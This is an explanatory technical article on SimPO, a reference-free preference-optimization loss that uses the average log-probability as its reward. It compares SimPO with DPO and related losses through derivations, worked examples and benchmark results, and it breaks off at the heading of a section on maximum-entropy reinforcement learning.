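# SimPO and the average log-probability reward

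## Background: preference pairs, DPO and the tests used to compare methods

SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) is a method for training a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better and one worse. Meng, Xia and Chen proposed it in May 2024 as a replacement for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), one of the most widely used such methods, and their paper was published at NeurIPS later that year. DPO scores a response by how much more probable it is under the model being trained than under a frozen copy of the starting model. SimPO doesn't use a frozen copy and instead scores a response by the trained model's average log-probability per token. It also trains the model to score the better response above the worse one by a fixed margin.

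### Log-probabilities and preference pairs

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The same computation can score a response that already exists: run the prompt and the response through the model and read off the probability of each token that actually occurs. The product of these numbers is the probability of the whole response. Since that product is tiny for any response of normal length, practitioners work with logarithms, which turn it into a sum:

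$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response of $|y|$ tokens, $y_i$ is its $i$-th token and $y_{<i}$ are the tokens before it. The policy $\pi$ is the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses. All logarithms are natural. A three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 has a log-probability of −0.69 − 0.22 − 1.39 = −2.30, the logarithm of 0.1.

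No log-probability in the sum can be positive, so the total tends to fall as a response gets longer. Twenty tokens at probability 0.5 add up to −13.9, and forty add up to −27.7, although the probability per token is the same. SimPO divides the sum by the number of tokens to address this.

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The subscripts stand for "winning" and "losing", the terms many papers use. The pair records which response is better, but not by how much. People can compare the responses, but in the SimPO experiments another model always does.

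To learn from such orderings, a training method needs a rule that links scores to choices. Nearly all of this literature uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It assumes that each response has a reward $r(x, y)$, a single number for its quality, and that

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x, y_w)}}{e^{r(x, y_w)} + e^{r(x, y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

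where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A reward gap of 1 gives the better one 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing. Fitting rewards to a set of labelled pairs then means minimizing $-\log \sigma(\text{gap})$, averaged over the pairs.

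### The DPO loss

The older route, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses this loss to fit a separate reward model: a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one score. Reinforcement learning then changes the policy so that it produces responses with high scores. This last stage maximizes the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence between the policy $\pi_\theta$ and a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from which training starts:

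$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

DPO stands in for this objective, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over responses sampled from the policy, so it is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy shifts towards responses that are improbable under the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: a reward model is only accurate on text like its training data, and without the penalty the policy can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.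 Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, describe the same term as a guard against overoptimization, in which the reward keeps rising while the responses get worse.

DPO starts from a known fact about this objective, namely that its best policy has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \cdot \frac{e^{r(x, y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The best policy is thus the reference model with each response reweighted by its reward. $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation round and solved it for the reward:

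$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The troublesome term now depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is the log-ratio of the two models, with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$. Call it $g$. It is the amount by which training has raised a response's log-probability:

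$$g(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The DPO loss is then the Bradley-Terry loss with $\beta g$ as the reward, averaged over the preference pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \, g(y_w) - \beta \, g(y_l)\big)\big]$$

The quantity $\beta \, g(y)$ is called DPO's implicit reward because it comes from the policy's own probabilities rather than from a separate reward model. The loss has no explicit KL term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL constraint enters through the reference model instead. DPO's match with the reinforcement-learning objective holds at the optimum and assumes that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model.

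Suppose, using invented numbers, that the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −100, and that after some training the policy gives them −115 and −103. The chosen response has gained 5 and the rejected one has lost 3, so with β = 0.1 the reward gap is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8. The Bradley-Terry probability of the correct ordering is then 69%, and the loss is 0.37. (At the start of training the two models are identical, so every gap is zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69.) The pair is correctly ordered under DPO's reward even though the rejected response is still far more probable than the chosen one, because the reward measures change since the start of training. Meng and colleagues set out to remove this feature of DPO.

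Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Each pair's update is weighted by $\sigma$ applied to the rejected response's implicit reward minus the chosen one's. This weight is 0.5 at the start of training and 0.31 in the example above, and it approaches 1 when the rejected response's implicit reward is much higher than the chosen one's. When Rafailov and colleagues left the weighting out, the model could degenerate.

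In the reinforcement-learning objective, β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference model. It has the same role in the DPO loss, though less obviously. A reward gap of 1 requires the two log-ratios to differ by 10 when β = 0.1 and by 100 when β = 0.01, so a smaller β lets the policy move further before the loss flattens out. Meng and colleagues tried 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 for DPO. SimPO's β, set between 2.0 and 2.5 in the original experiments, is not on a comparable scale because it multiplies an average over tokens.

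DPO also needs the reference model's log-probabilities for both responses in every pair. Standard implementations run the reference model alongside the policy throughout training, which takes extra memory and compute. Because the reference model never changes, one could instead run it over the data separately, and Meng and colleagues acknowledge that DPO implemented this way could match SimPO's memory use.

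### The Base and Instruct settings

Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with DPO and seven other methods on two open-weight models, Mistral AI's Mistral-7B and Meta's Llama-3-8B, which have 7 and 8 billion parameters. They tested each model in a Base and an Instruct setting and encouraged other researchers to adopt the same four settings. Within each setting, they trained every method from the same starting model, with one pass over the preference data in batches of 128 pairs.

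The Base setting follows the recipe in *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023). It starts with a model trained only to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns this model into a usable assistant by training it to imitate the responses in UltraChat-200k, a set of about 200,000 dialogues generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Preference training on the UltraFeedback dataset follows, with the SFT model as DPO's reference model. All the data used after pretraining are publicly available.

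Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets for *UltraFeedback*. For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from GPT-4 to the much weaker Alpaca-7B, and had each write a response. GPT-4 then rated every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Tunstall and colleagues turned each set of four rated responses into one pair by taking the response with the highest mean rating as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected. They used a random response instead of the worst one because this gave more varied and harder pairs.

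In the Instruct setting, training starts from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were already tuned to follow instructions. These are stronger starting points, but the full details of their training are not public. Meng and colleagues kept the UltraFeedback prompts but replaced the responses with five per prompt, sampled from the starting model itself at temperature 0.8, which makes sampling somewhat less random than using the model's raw probabilities. A reward model ranked the five, and the best and worst became the chosen and rejected responses. The policy therefore learns from text close to what it would produce anyway, whereas in the Base setting it learns from other models' text. They generated these responses only once, before training, so the data still do not follow the policy as it changes.

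Their first ranker was PairRM, which Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) introduced in *LLM-Blender*. Most reward models score one response at a time, but PairRM takes the prompt and two candidates together and estimates which is better, on the reasoning that small differences between good answers are easier to detect side by side. The original design compares every pair in both orders (20 comparisons for five candidates) and adds up the results to rank the candidates.

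Meng and colleagues later relabelled the Llama-3-Instruct data with a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, and used ArmoRM again for a model built on Google's Gemma-2-9B. Wang, Xiong and colleagues built ArmoRM on Llama-3-8B in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024). It predicts 19 ratings, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and a small second network uses the prompt to set how much each rating counts. Most ratings rose with verbosity, so Wang and colleagues subtracted just enough of the verbosity rating from each one to bring its correlation with verbosity to zero on UltraFeedback. On RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model picks the better of two responses, ArmoRM scored 89.0, against 84.2 for GPT-4 Turbo prompted to act as a judge.

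The Base and Instruct settings differ in the starting model, the source of the responses and the ranker, so a difference in their results can't be attributed to any one of these alone. Switching from PairRM to ArmoRM gives a cleaner comparison for Llama-3-Instruct, because it changes the labels but not the starting model.

### AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench

All three tests use open-ended prompts, and a version of GPT-4 grades the responses. In the table, "GPT-4 Turbo" means OpenAI's GPT-4-Preview-1106.

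| | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v0.1 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 805 | 500 | 80, with two turns each |
| Baseline model | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4-0314 | none |
| Judge | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo |
| Score | raw and length-controlled win rate | win rate | mean rating from 1 to 10 |

In AlpacaEval 2, the judge compares the tested model's response with one from the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, in random order and outputs the probability that the tested model's response is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities, in percent, so a model that equals GPT-4 Turbo scores 50%. The judge is biased toward longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be detailed.

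Their remedy is the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of what the win rate would be if both responses had the same length. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$p(\text{win}) = \sigma\big(a + b \tanh(\Delta / s) + c \, d_x\big)$$

Here $a$ is the tested model's general strength relative to the baseline, $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two responses, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $d_x$ is the difficulty of prompt $x$. Because tanh levels off, the length term barely changes once the difference in length is large. Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulties once, from all models on the leaderboard, and fit $a$, $b$ and $c$ for each model separately. They then set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over the 805 prompts.

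Arena-Hard uses harder prompts. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, began with 200,000 prompts that users had typed into Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models. GPT-4 Turbo checked each prompt for seven qualities, such as specificity and the need for domain knowledge, and Li and colleagues discarded prompts with fewer than six. They sorted the rest by topic and drew two from each of 250 topics. Many of the resulting 500 prompts involve technical problem-solving. The judge first writes its own answer, then compares the two responses on a five-point scale, where a heavy defeat counts more than a narrow one. It judges each pair twice with the order swapped, to offset any preference for a particular position. A Bradley-Terry fit turns the 1,000 verdicts into a win rate against GPT-4-0314. Li and colleagues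 also describe an optional correction for length and formatting, but the SimPO comparisons use the win rate without it.

MT-Bench is the oldest and smallest of the three. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote ten questions by hand in each of eight categories, including writing, math and coding, and gave each question a follow-up. The judge sees one model's answers at a time and rates them from 1 to 10. Zheng and colleagues warned that grading answers singly may miss small differences between models. Li and colleagues later measured how often each benchmark separates two models, meaning that their 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. Among pairs drawn from 20 well-known models, Arena-Hard separated 87.4%, length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 separated 83.2% and MT-Bench separated 22.6%. Those 20 models came from many companies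 and differed widely in size. Versions of one 8-billion-parameter model that differ only in the training loss are probably much closer together, so MT-Bench is unlikely to rank them reliably.

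## The average log-probability reward and the SimPO loss

SimPO's reward for a response is its average log-probability under the policy, times a constant:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \cdot \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{|y|}$$

Here $|y|$ is again the number of tokens, and β is a positive constant that sets the scale. The reward is never positive, and it would reach zero only if the policy gave every token a probability of 1. Meng and colleagues put this reward into the Bradley-Terry model in place of DPO's log-ratio. They also subtract a second constant, the target reward margin γ, from the reward gap:

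$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l) - \gamma\big)\big]$$

When the chosen response's reward exceeds the rejected response's by exactly γ, the loss on the pair is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so γ is a target rather than a hard constraint.

The exponential of the average log-probability is the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

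$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

The earlier three-token example had a probability of 0.1, so the geometric mean of its token probabilities is the cube root of 0.1, or 0.46. Perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text, is one divided by this mean, here 2.15. A model that always chose evenly between two tokens would have a perplexity of 2. SimPO's reward is therefore −β times the logarithm of the perplexity, and training on it lowers the perplexity of chosen responses relative to rejected ones. *SimPER* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same identity to build a loss with no constants to tune.

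An invented pair shows how the numbers fit together, with β = 2 and γ = 1:

| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 100 | 40 |
| Summed log-probability | −80 | −40 |
| Average log-probability | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Geometric mean | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Perplexity | 2.23 | 2.72 |
| SimPO reward | −1.6 | −2.0 |

The summed log-probability ranks the rejected response far above the chosen one, mostly because the rejected response is shorter, while the average ranks the chosen response higher. The reward gap is 0.4, which is 0.6 below the margin, so the loss is −log σ(−0.6) = 1.04.

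### The gradient, beside DPO's

Let $u$ stand for the reward gap minus γ. The derivative of $-\log \sigma(u)$ with respect to $u$ is $-\sigma(-u)$, and the chain rule does the rest:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\beta \, \mathbb{E}\left[s \left(\frac{1}{|y_w|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\right)\right]$$

$$s = \sigma\big(r(x, y_l) - r(x, y_w) + \gamma\big)$$

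Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so the first term in the bracket raises the chosen response's probability and the second lowers the rejected one's. The weight $s$ scales the pair's contribution to the update. In the example, it is σ(0.6) = 0.65. If the labels were swapped, the reward gap would be −0.4 and the weight would be 0.80.

DPO's gradient has the same shape without the division by length:

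$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta \, \mathbb{E}\Big[d \, \big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Under DPO, the weight $d$ is 1/2 for every pair at the start of training, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) also notes. Under SimPO, the weights differ from the first step because the reward depends on the policy's own probabilities, not on how much they have changed. SimPO therefore starts by giving the most weight to the pairs that the starting model ranks in the wrong order.

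Dividing by length changes the balance between the two responses. At the start of DPO training with β = 0.1, every token in the example pair has a coefficient of 0.05, so the coefficients of the chosen response, which has two and a half times as many tokens, add up to two and a half times as much. Meng and colleagues argue that long responses can dominate DPO training in this way. Under SimPO, each chosen token has a coefficient of 0.013 and each rejected token 0.032, so the coefficients add up to 1.29 for either response. This balance matters more than the overall scale, which has little effect because the Adam optimizer they used rescales its steps.

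### Why both probabilities can fall

The loss depends on the two averages only through their difference. Suppose training moves the averages in the example from −0.8 and −1.0 to −1.2 and −2.0. The reward gap grows from 0.4 to 1.6 and the loss drops from 1.04 to 0.44, but the chosen response becomes much less probable, as its summed log-probability falls from −80 to −120.

This can happen even though the gradient contains a push up on the chosen response, because both pushes act on the same parameters. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out when the push down wins. Write $G_w$ and $G_l$ for the gradients of the two average log-probabilities. For a small step of size η on one pair, the averages change by approximately

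$$\Delta_w = \eta \beta s \left(\|G_w\|^2 - G_w \cdot G_l\right), \qquad \Delta_l = \eta \beta s \left(G_w \cdot G_l - \|G_l\|^2\right)$$

Subtracting the rejected response's change from the chosen response's change gives $\eta \beta s \, \|G_w - G_l\|^2$. This is never negative, so the step cannot narrow the gap between the two responses. But the chosen response loses probability whenever $G_w \cdot G_l$ exceeds $\|G_w\|^2$, which requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient to be larger.

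Similar directions are common because the two responses answer the same prompt and often share wording. Yuan and colleagues showed this by training GPT-2 small, an early and very small language model, with DPO to label the sentiment of short texts. When the two responses were just "Positive." and "Negative.", the probability of the correct one rose. When identical words followed the label in both responses, the probability of the correct response fell, and longer shared endings made it fall further. They also trained Mistral-7B with SimPO on a dataset of summaries, and the average log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses fell together. SimPO has some advantage over DPO when the two responses differ greatly in length. Its condition for moving them in the right directions is then easier to meet, since in DPO the longer response tends to have the larger gradient.

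Xiao and colleagues also saw chosen responses become less probable in SimPO runs on Mistral-7B, under several choices of the constants. They attribute this to the gradient of the rejected response's log-probability, which they write as $\nabla p / p$ and say becomes huge as the response's probability $p$ approaches zero. This overstates the effect, because $\nabla p$ shrinks along with $p$. In a standard language model, the gradient of one token's log-probability with respect to the model's output scores can't exceed √2 in length. A weaker version of the argument does hold, since the push on a chosen token fades as its probability approaches 1, while the push on a rejected token does not fade as its probability approaches 0. Only the pair's weight $s$ then limits the push on the rejected token.

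A fall in the chosen response's probability can be harmless, since the probability may go to other good responses, but it is more worrying when the chosen response is a correct proof or a human demonstration that the model should reproduce. The SimPO loss also has no term to keep the policy near its starting point. Meng and colleagues instead rely on a small learning rate, varied training data and the robustness of large models, and concede that a model could in principle reach a low loss while its text degenerates.

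Adding an SFT term to the SimPO loss directly raises the chosen response's log-probability. In a test on Llama-3-Instruct with the ArmoRM labels, this term raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 55.7% to 64.1%, recovering part of the drop from the starting model's 68.7%. But the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 53.7% to 41.4%. The standard SimPO loss leaves this term out.

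### Earlier uses of the average log-probability

Translation researchers were dividing log-probabilities by length about a decade before SimPO. *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) cites examples from 2013 onwards. Their systems used beam search, which keeps several partial translations at each step and returns the best-scoring one at the end. If the score is a plain sum of log-probabilities, the search favors short translations. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a gentler correction that divides the sum by $(5 + |y|)^\alpha / 6^\alpha$, where α controls the correction's strength. Together with a second adjustment, it raised the system's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 30.3 to 31.4.

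Multiple-choice tests of language models raise the same difficulty, because the option with the highest probability counts as the model's answer, and the options differ in length. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) lists dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens among the usual corrections. When OpenAI evaluated GPT-3, it used this correction for some tasks and the raw sum of log-probabilities for others.

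In these cases the average only ranks finished candidates and doesn't affect training. In *BRIO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a model on such a score. They generated several summaries of each news article and ranked them by overlap with a human-written summary. They trained the model to give better summaries a higher length-normalized log-probability, with a margin that grew with the difference in rank. They had to combine this ranking loss with ordinary training on the human summaries, because a model trained on the ranking loss alone could no longer write summaries. SimPO has no second loss, and its models still write well, probably in part because of the small learning rate and the single pass over the data.

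Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, adapted the BRIO loss to preference data. Their score is the average log-probability, exactly as in SimPO apart from the factor β, and their loss needs no reference model. For a single pair it is

$$\max\left(0, \; \frac{1}{|y_l|} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\right) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

where the last term is an SFT loss on the better response. They dropped the margin because results were good without it and tuning it took too long. The first term is therefore zero as soon as a pair is in the right order, as the example pair already is, whereas SimPO still pushes on that pair with a weight of 0.65. In a human comparison on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, RRHF was about level with PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF, with 27 wins, 48 ties and 25 losses.

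ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) appeared in March 2024, two months before SimPO. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) observed that SFT on chosen responses alone also made the rejected ones more probable, the opposite of SimPO, under which both become less probable. They kept the SFT loss and added a penalty, a logistic loss on the difference between the two responses' log-odds, $\log \frac{P}{1 - P}$, where $P$ is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. For the example pair, the log-odds differ by 0.34 and the average log-probabilities by 0.2.

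The table compares these losses and that of CPO (Contrastive Preference Optimization), a method from machine translation. "Gap" means the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's.

| | Score of a response | Ranking term | SFT term | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | β × log-ratio to the reference model | −log σ(gap) | no | yes |
| RRHF | average log-probability | max(0, −gap) | yes | no |
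| CPO | β × summed log-probability | −log σ(gap) | yes | no |
| ORPO | log-odds of the geometric mean | −log σ(gap) | yes | no |
| SimPO | β × average log-probability | −log σ(gap − γ) | no | no |

In May 2024, SimPO was a new combination of existing ingredients. Compared with RRHF, it replaces the cut-off at zero with the logistic loss, restores a margin and drops the SFT term. Compared with DPO, it removes the reference model, divides by length and subtracts γ. Averaging log-probabilities and removing the reference model are separate choices, since CPO uses summed log-probabilities without a reference model, and Meng and colleagues also tried DPO with length normalization. However, according to the documentation for PyTorch's *torchtune.rlhf.loss.SimPOLoss*, a ready-made implementation, the averaging makes the reference model unnecessary.

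DPO's reward gap equals β times the difference between the policy's two summed log-probabilities, minus the same quantity for the reference model. The reference model's term never changes during training, so it acts as a margin that differs from pair to pair. If the example's log-probabilities came from the reference model, this margin would be 0.1 × (−80 + 40) = −4 at β = 0.1. SimPO instead uses the same γ for every pair. Its reward is also not derived from the reinforcement-learning objective, as DPO's is. Meng and colleagues chose it to resemble the score that guides generation, and they leave a fuller theoretical analysis to future work.

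### Run time and memory

Meng and colleagues found that, by dropping the reference model, SimPO cut run time by roughly 20% and peak memory per GPU by about 10% compared with a standard DPO implementation in the Llama-3-Base setting on eight H100 GPUs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that DPO's reference model doubles memory use, but the measured difference was much smaller. Although the reference model is as large as the policy, it is frozen, so it needs no memory for gradients or the optimizer's running averages.

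Meng and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that DPO could match SimPO's memory use by running the reference model separately, but said this was not standard practice. Some developers have since adopted it. For *Tulu 3* (2024), a family of openly documented models with up to 70 billion parameters, the developers computed the reference log-probabilities once, stored them and trained without the reference model in memory. This and a second change lowered memory use and left the training losses nearly identical. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), the DPO code in open-instruct, the training library of the research institute Ai2, works the same way.

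Storing the log-probabilities helps less with run time. The reference model still has to process every response once, which takes as much computation as before when training makes a single pass over the data, as in the SimPO experiments. As a rule of thumb, computing the gradients takes about twice as long as computing the log-probabilities, so removing the reference model should save about a quarter of the work, close to the measured 20%. SimPO is therefore still faster in single-pass training, but its memory savings depend on how the DPO code handles the reference model.

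## Whether the reward matches how a model generates text

Meng and colleagues justify SimPO's reward by arguing that a model generates text roughly according to its average log-probability. DPO's reward does not track this average because it depends on a reference model that is not used in generation. They hypothesize that training on the average itself would therefore give better responses.

### How often DPO's reward and the average disagree

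There is good evidence that DPO's reward doesn't match how a model generates text. Meng and colleagues looked at the UltraFeedback training pairs that a DPO model's reward ranked correctly. In almost half of them, the chosen response had a lower average log-probability than the rejected one. This can't happen with SimPO, because its reward is β times the average log-probability.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, found much the same in public models. They measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the chosen response the higher probability. On one public preference dataset, four preference-tuned models reached only 53% to 54% with length-normalized probabilities and 40% to 42% without normalization. Chosen responses are usually longer, which lowers their summed log-probability. Zephyr and Tulu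 2 were tuned with DPO, and Llama 2 Chat and Gemma 7B IT with RLHF, so the mismatch is not limited to DPO.

Some of it is there by design. If $q$ is the share of raters who prefer the chosen response, Chen and colleagues show that perfect DPO or RLHF training gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{q}{1 - q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

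In the earlier DPO example, the reference model gave the chosen response a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −100, which makes the rejected response about 485 million times more probable. If 75% of raters prefer the chosen response and β = 0.1, the second factor is $3^{10}$, or about 59,000. The perfectly trained policy would still make the rejected response about 8,200 times more probable than the chosen one.

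*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) makes the same point about the exact optimum, and proposes to fix the mismatch between reward and generation by changing generation instead of training. Its method picks each token by the ratio of the DPO model's probability to the SFT model's, choosing only among tokens to which the DPO model assigns sufficiently high probability.

Design doesn't account for most of the disagreement, though. Chen and colleagues estimated that perfect training would give the four models median ranking accuracies of 93% to 99% with ordinary probabilities. Real training falls far short. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data. By the time validation loss was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly.

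They also worked out why this is so hard. DPO's loss can fall a long way before the order of the policy's probabilities for the two responses changes. Let $c$ be the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response minus that for the chosen one. The policy ranks the pair correctly only once the DPO loss on it is at most $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$. In the example, $c$ is 20, so the threshold is 0.13, but the loss had only fallen to 0.37.

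### What decides the output when a model generates text

The premise about generation is weaker. Ordinary sampling draws one token at a time from the model's distribution, so a response's summed log-probability determines how likely the model is to generate it. In the worked pair from the previous section, the sums are −80 for the chosen response and −40 for the rejected one. The model is therefore $e^{40}$ (about $2 \times 10^{17}$) times more likely to generate the rejected response, although SimPO's reward ranks the chosen one higher. Chen and colleagues object to length-normalized ranking accuracy on the grounds that there is no clear way to sample from a length-normalized likelihood.

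That ratio overstates the practical problem. Neither string will almost certainly ever be sampled, since even the likelier one has a probability of $e^{-40}$. There are also vastly more possible 100-token responses than 40-token ones, so long responses can be common even though each one has a low probability. Sampling also does not maximize either score. On average, the summed log-probability of a sampled response is minus the policy's entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over responses.

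The benchmark responses came from other procedures again:

| Procedure | What decides the output | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling at reduced temperature | token probabilities, sharpened at each step | AlpacaEval 2 |
| Greedy decoding | the most probable token at each step | Arena-Hard |
| Beam search with length normalization | the highest average (or a similar score) among finished candidates | machine translation |
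| Length-normalized multiple choice | the highest average among the given options | some tests of knowledge and reasoning |

On AlpacaEval 2, Meng and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.7 for Mistral-Base, 0.5 for Mistral-Instruct and 0.9 for both Llama-3 settings. This sampling doesn't divide anything by length, and greedy decoding doesn't compare finished responses. They cite beam search and multiple choice as precedents for the average. Both fit the premise, but neither produced the chat responses they used to evaluate SimPO.

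A looser version of the premise is true. All these procedures favor tokens that are probable given the preceding text, and raising a response's average log-probability raises those probabilities overall. Raising the sum does too. The way chat models generate text is a reason to score responses by the policy's own probabilities, without a reference model, but not much of a reason to prefer the average to the sum. The argument for dividing by length has to be based on how the division affects training.

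### Does removing the mismatch give better responses?

Meng and colleagues support this step by measuring reward accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which a method's own reward ranks the chosen response above the rejected one. SimPO consistently had higher reward accuracy than DPO on UltraFeedback. They conclude that SimPO's reward generalizes better and leads to better responses.

In several experiments, models that ranked existing responses better did not always write better ones. In SimPO's own tests, increasing γ kept raising reward accuracy, but the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell. When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first, but once the weights had moved far enough from the reference model, the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment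 Algorithms* (2024) reports that larger log-likelihood gaps between better and worse responses did not correspond to better performance.

SimPO's higher win rates don't settle whether the mismatch matters either, because SimPO and DPO also differ in other ways. A closer test adds length normalization to DPO but keeps the reference model, and with it the mismatch. On Mistral-Base, Meng and colleagues found that this raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 21.0%, close to SimPO's 21.5%. On Mistral-Instruct, it lowered DPO's rate from 26.8% to 21.7%, while SimPO reached 32.1%. The mismatch therefore explains little of SimPO's lead on Mistral-Base, though it could explain some of it on Mistral-Instruct.

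Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, argue that SimPO also has a mismatch between its reward and how a model generates text. The first tokens of a response are the most uncertain, and a bad start can spoil the rest, but an average over hundreds of tokens gives them very little weight. To check that beginnings matter, they cut the responses in 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs at various points, had two models complete the fragments and scored the results with ArmoRM. The difference in quality between chosen and rejected responses appeared early and grew more slowly as the fragments got longer.

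Their remedy is to cut the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one before training. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent:

| | Mistral-Base | Llama-3-Base |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 12.9 | 16.9 |
| DPO, equal lengths | 24.7 | 28.4 |
| SimPO | 20.0 | 28.0 |
| SimPO, equal lengths | 24.2 | 33.8 |

Cutting each response to 25%, 50% or 75% of its own length did not help SimPO, so the benefit came from making the lengths equal, not just from training on shorter text. The benefit also depended on the data. In one Llama-3 setting, where only 93.8% of pairs kept their order after the cut, SimPO's score fell by 2.8 points.

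These results support the idea that SimPO's reward does not perfectly match how a model generates text, but they also weaken the original argument. With equal lengths, DPO performed as well as SimPO on Mistral-Base, even though DPO's reward still contained the reference model. A Gemma-2 model that Xiao, Chen and colleagues trained with ordinary DPO also reached 78.4%, despite the mismatch.

### A derivation from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

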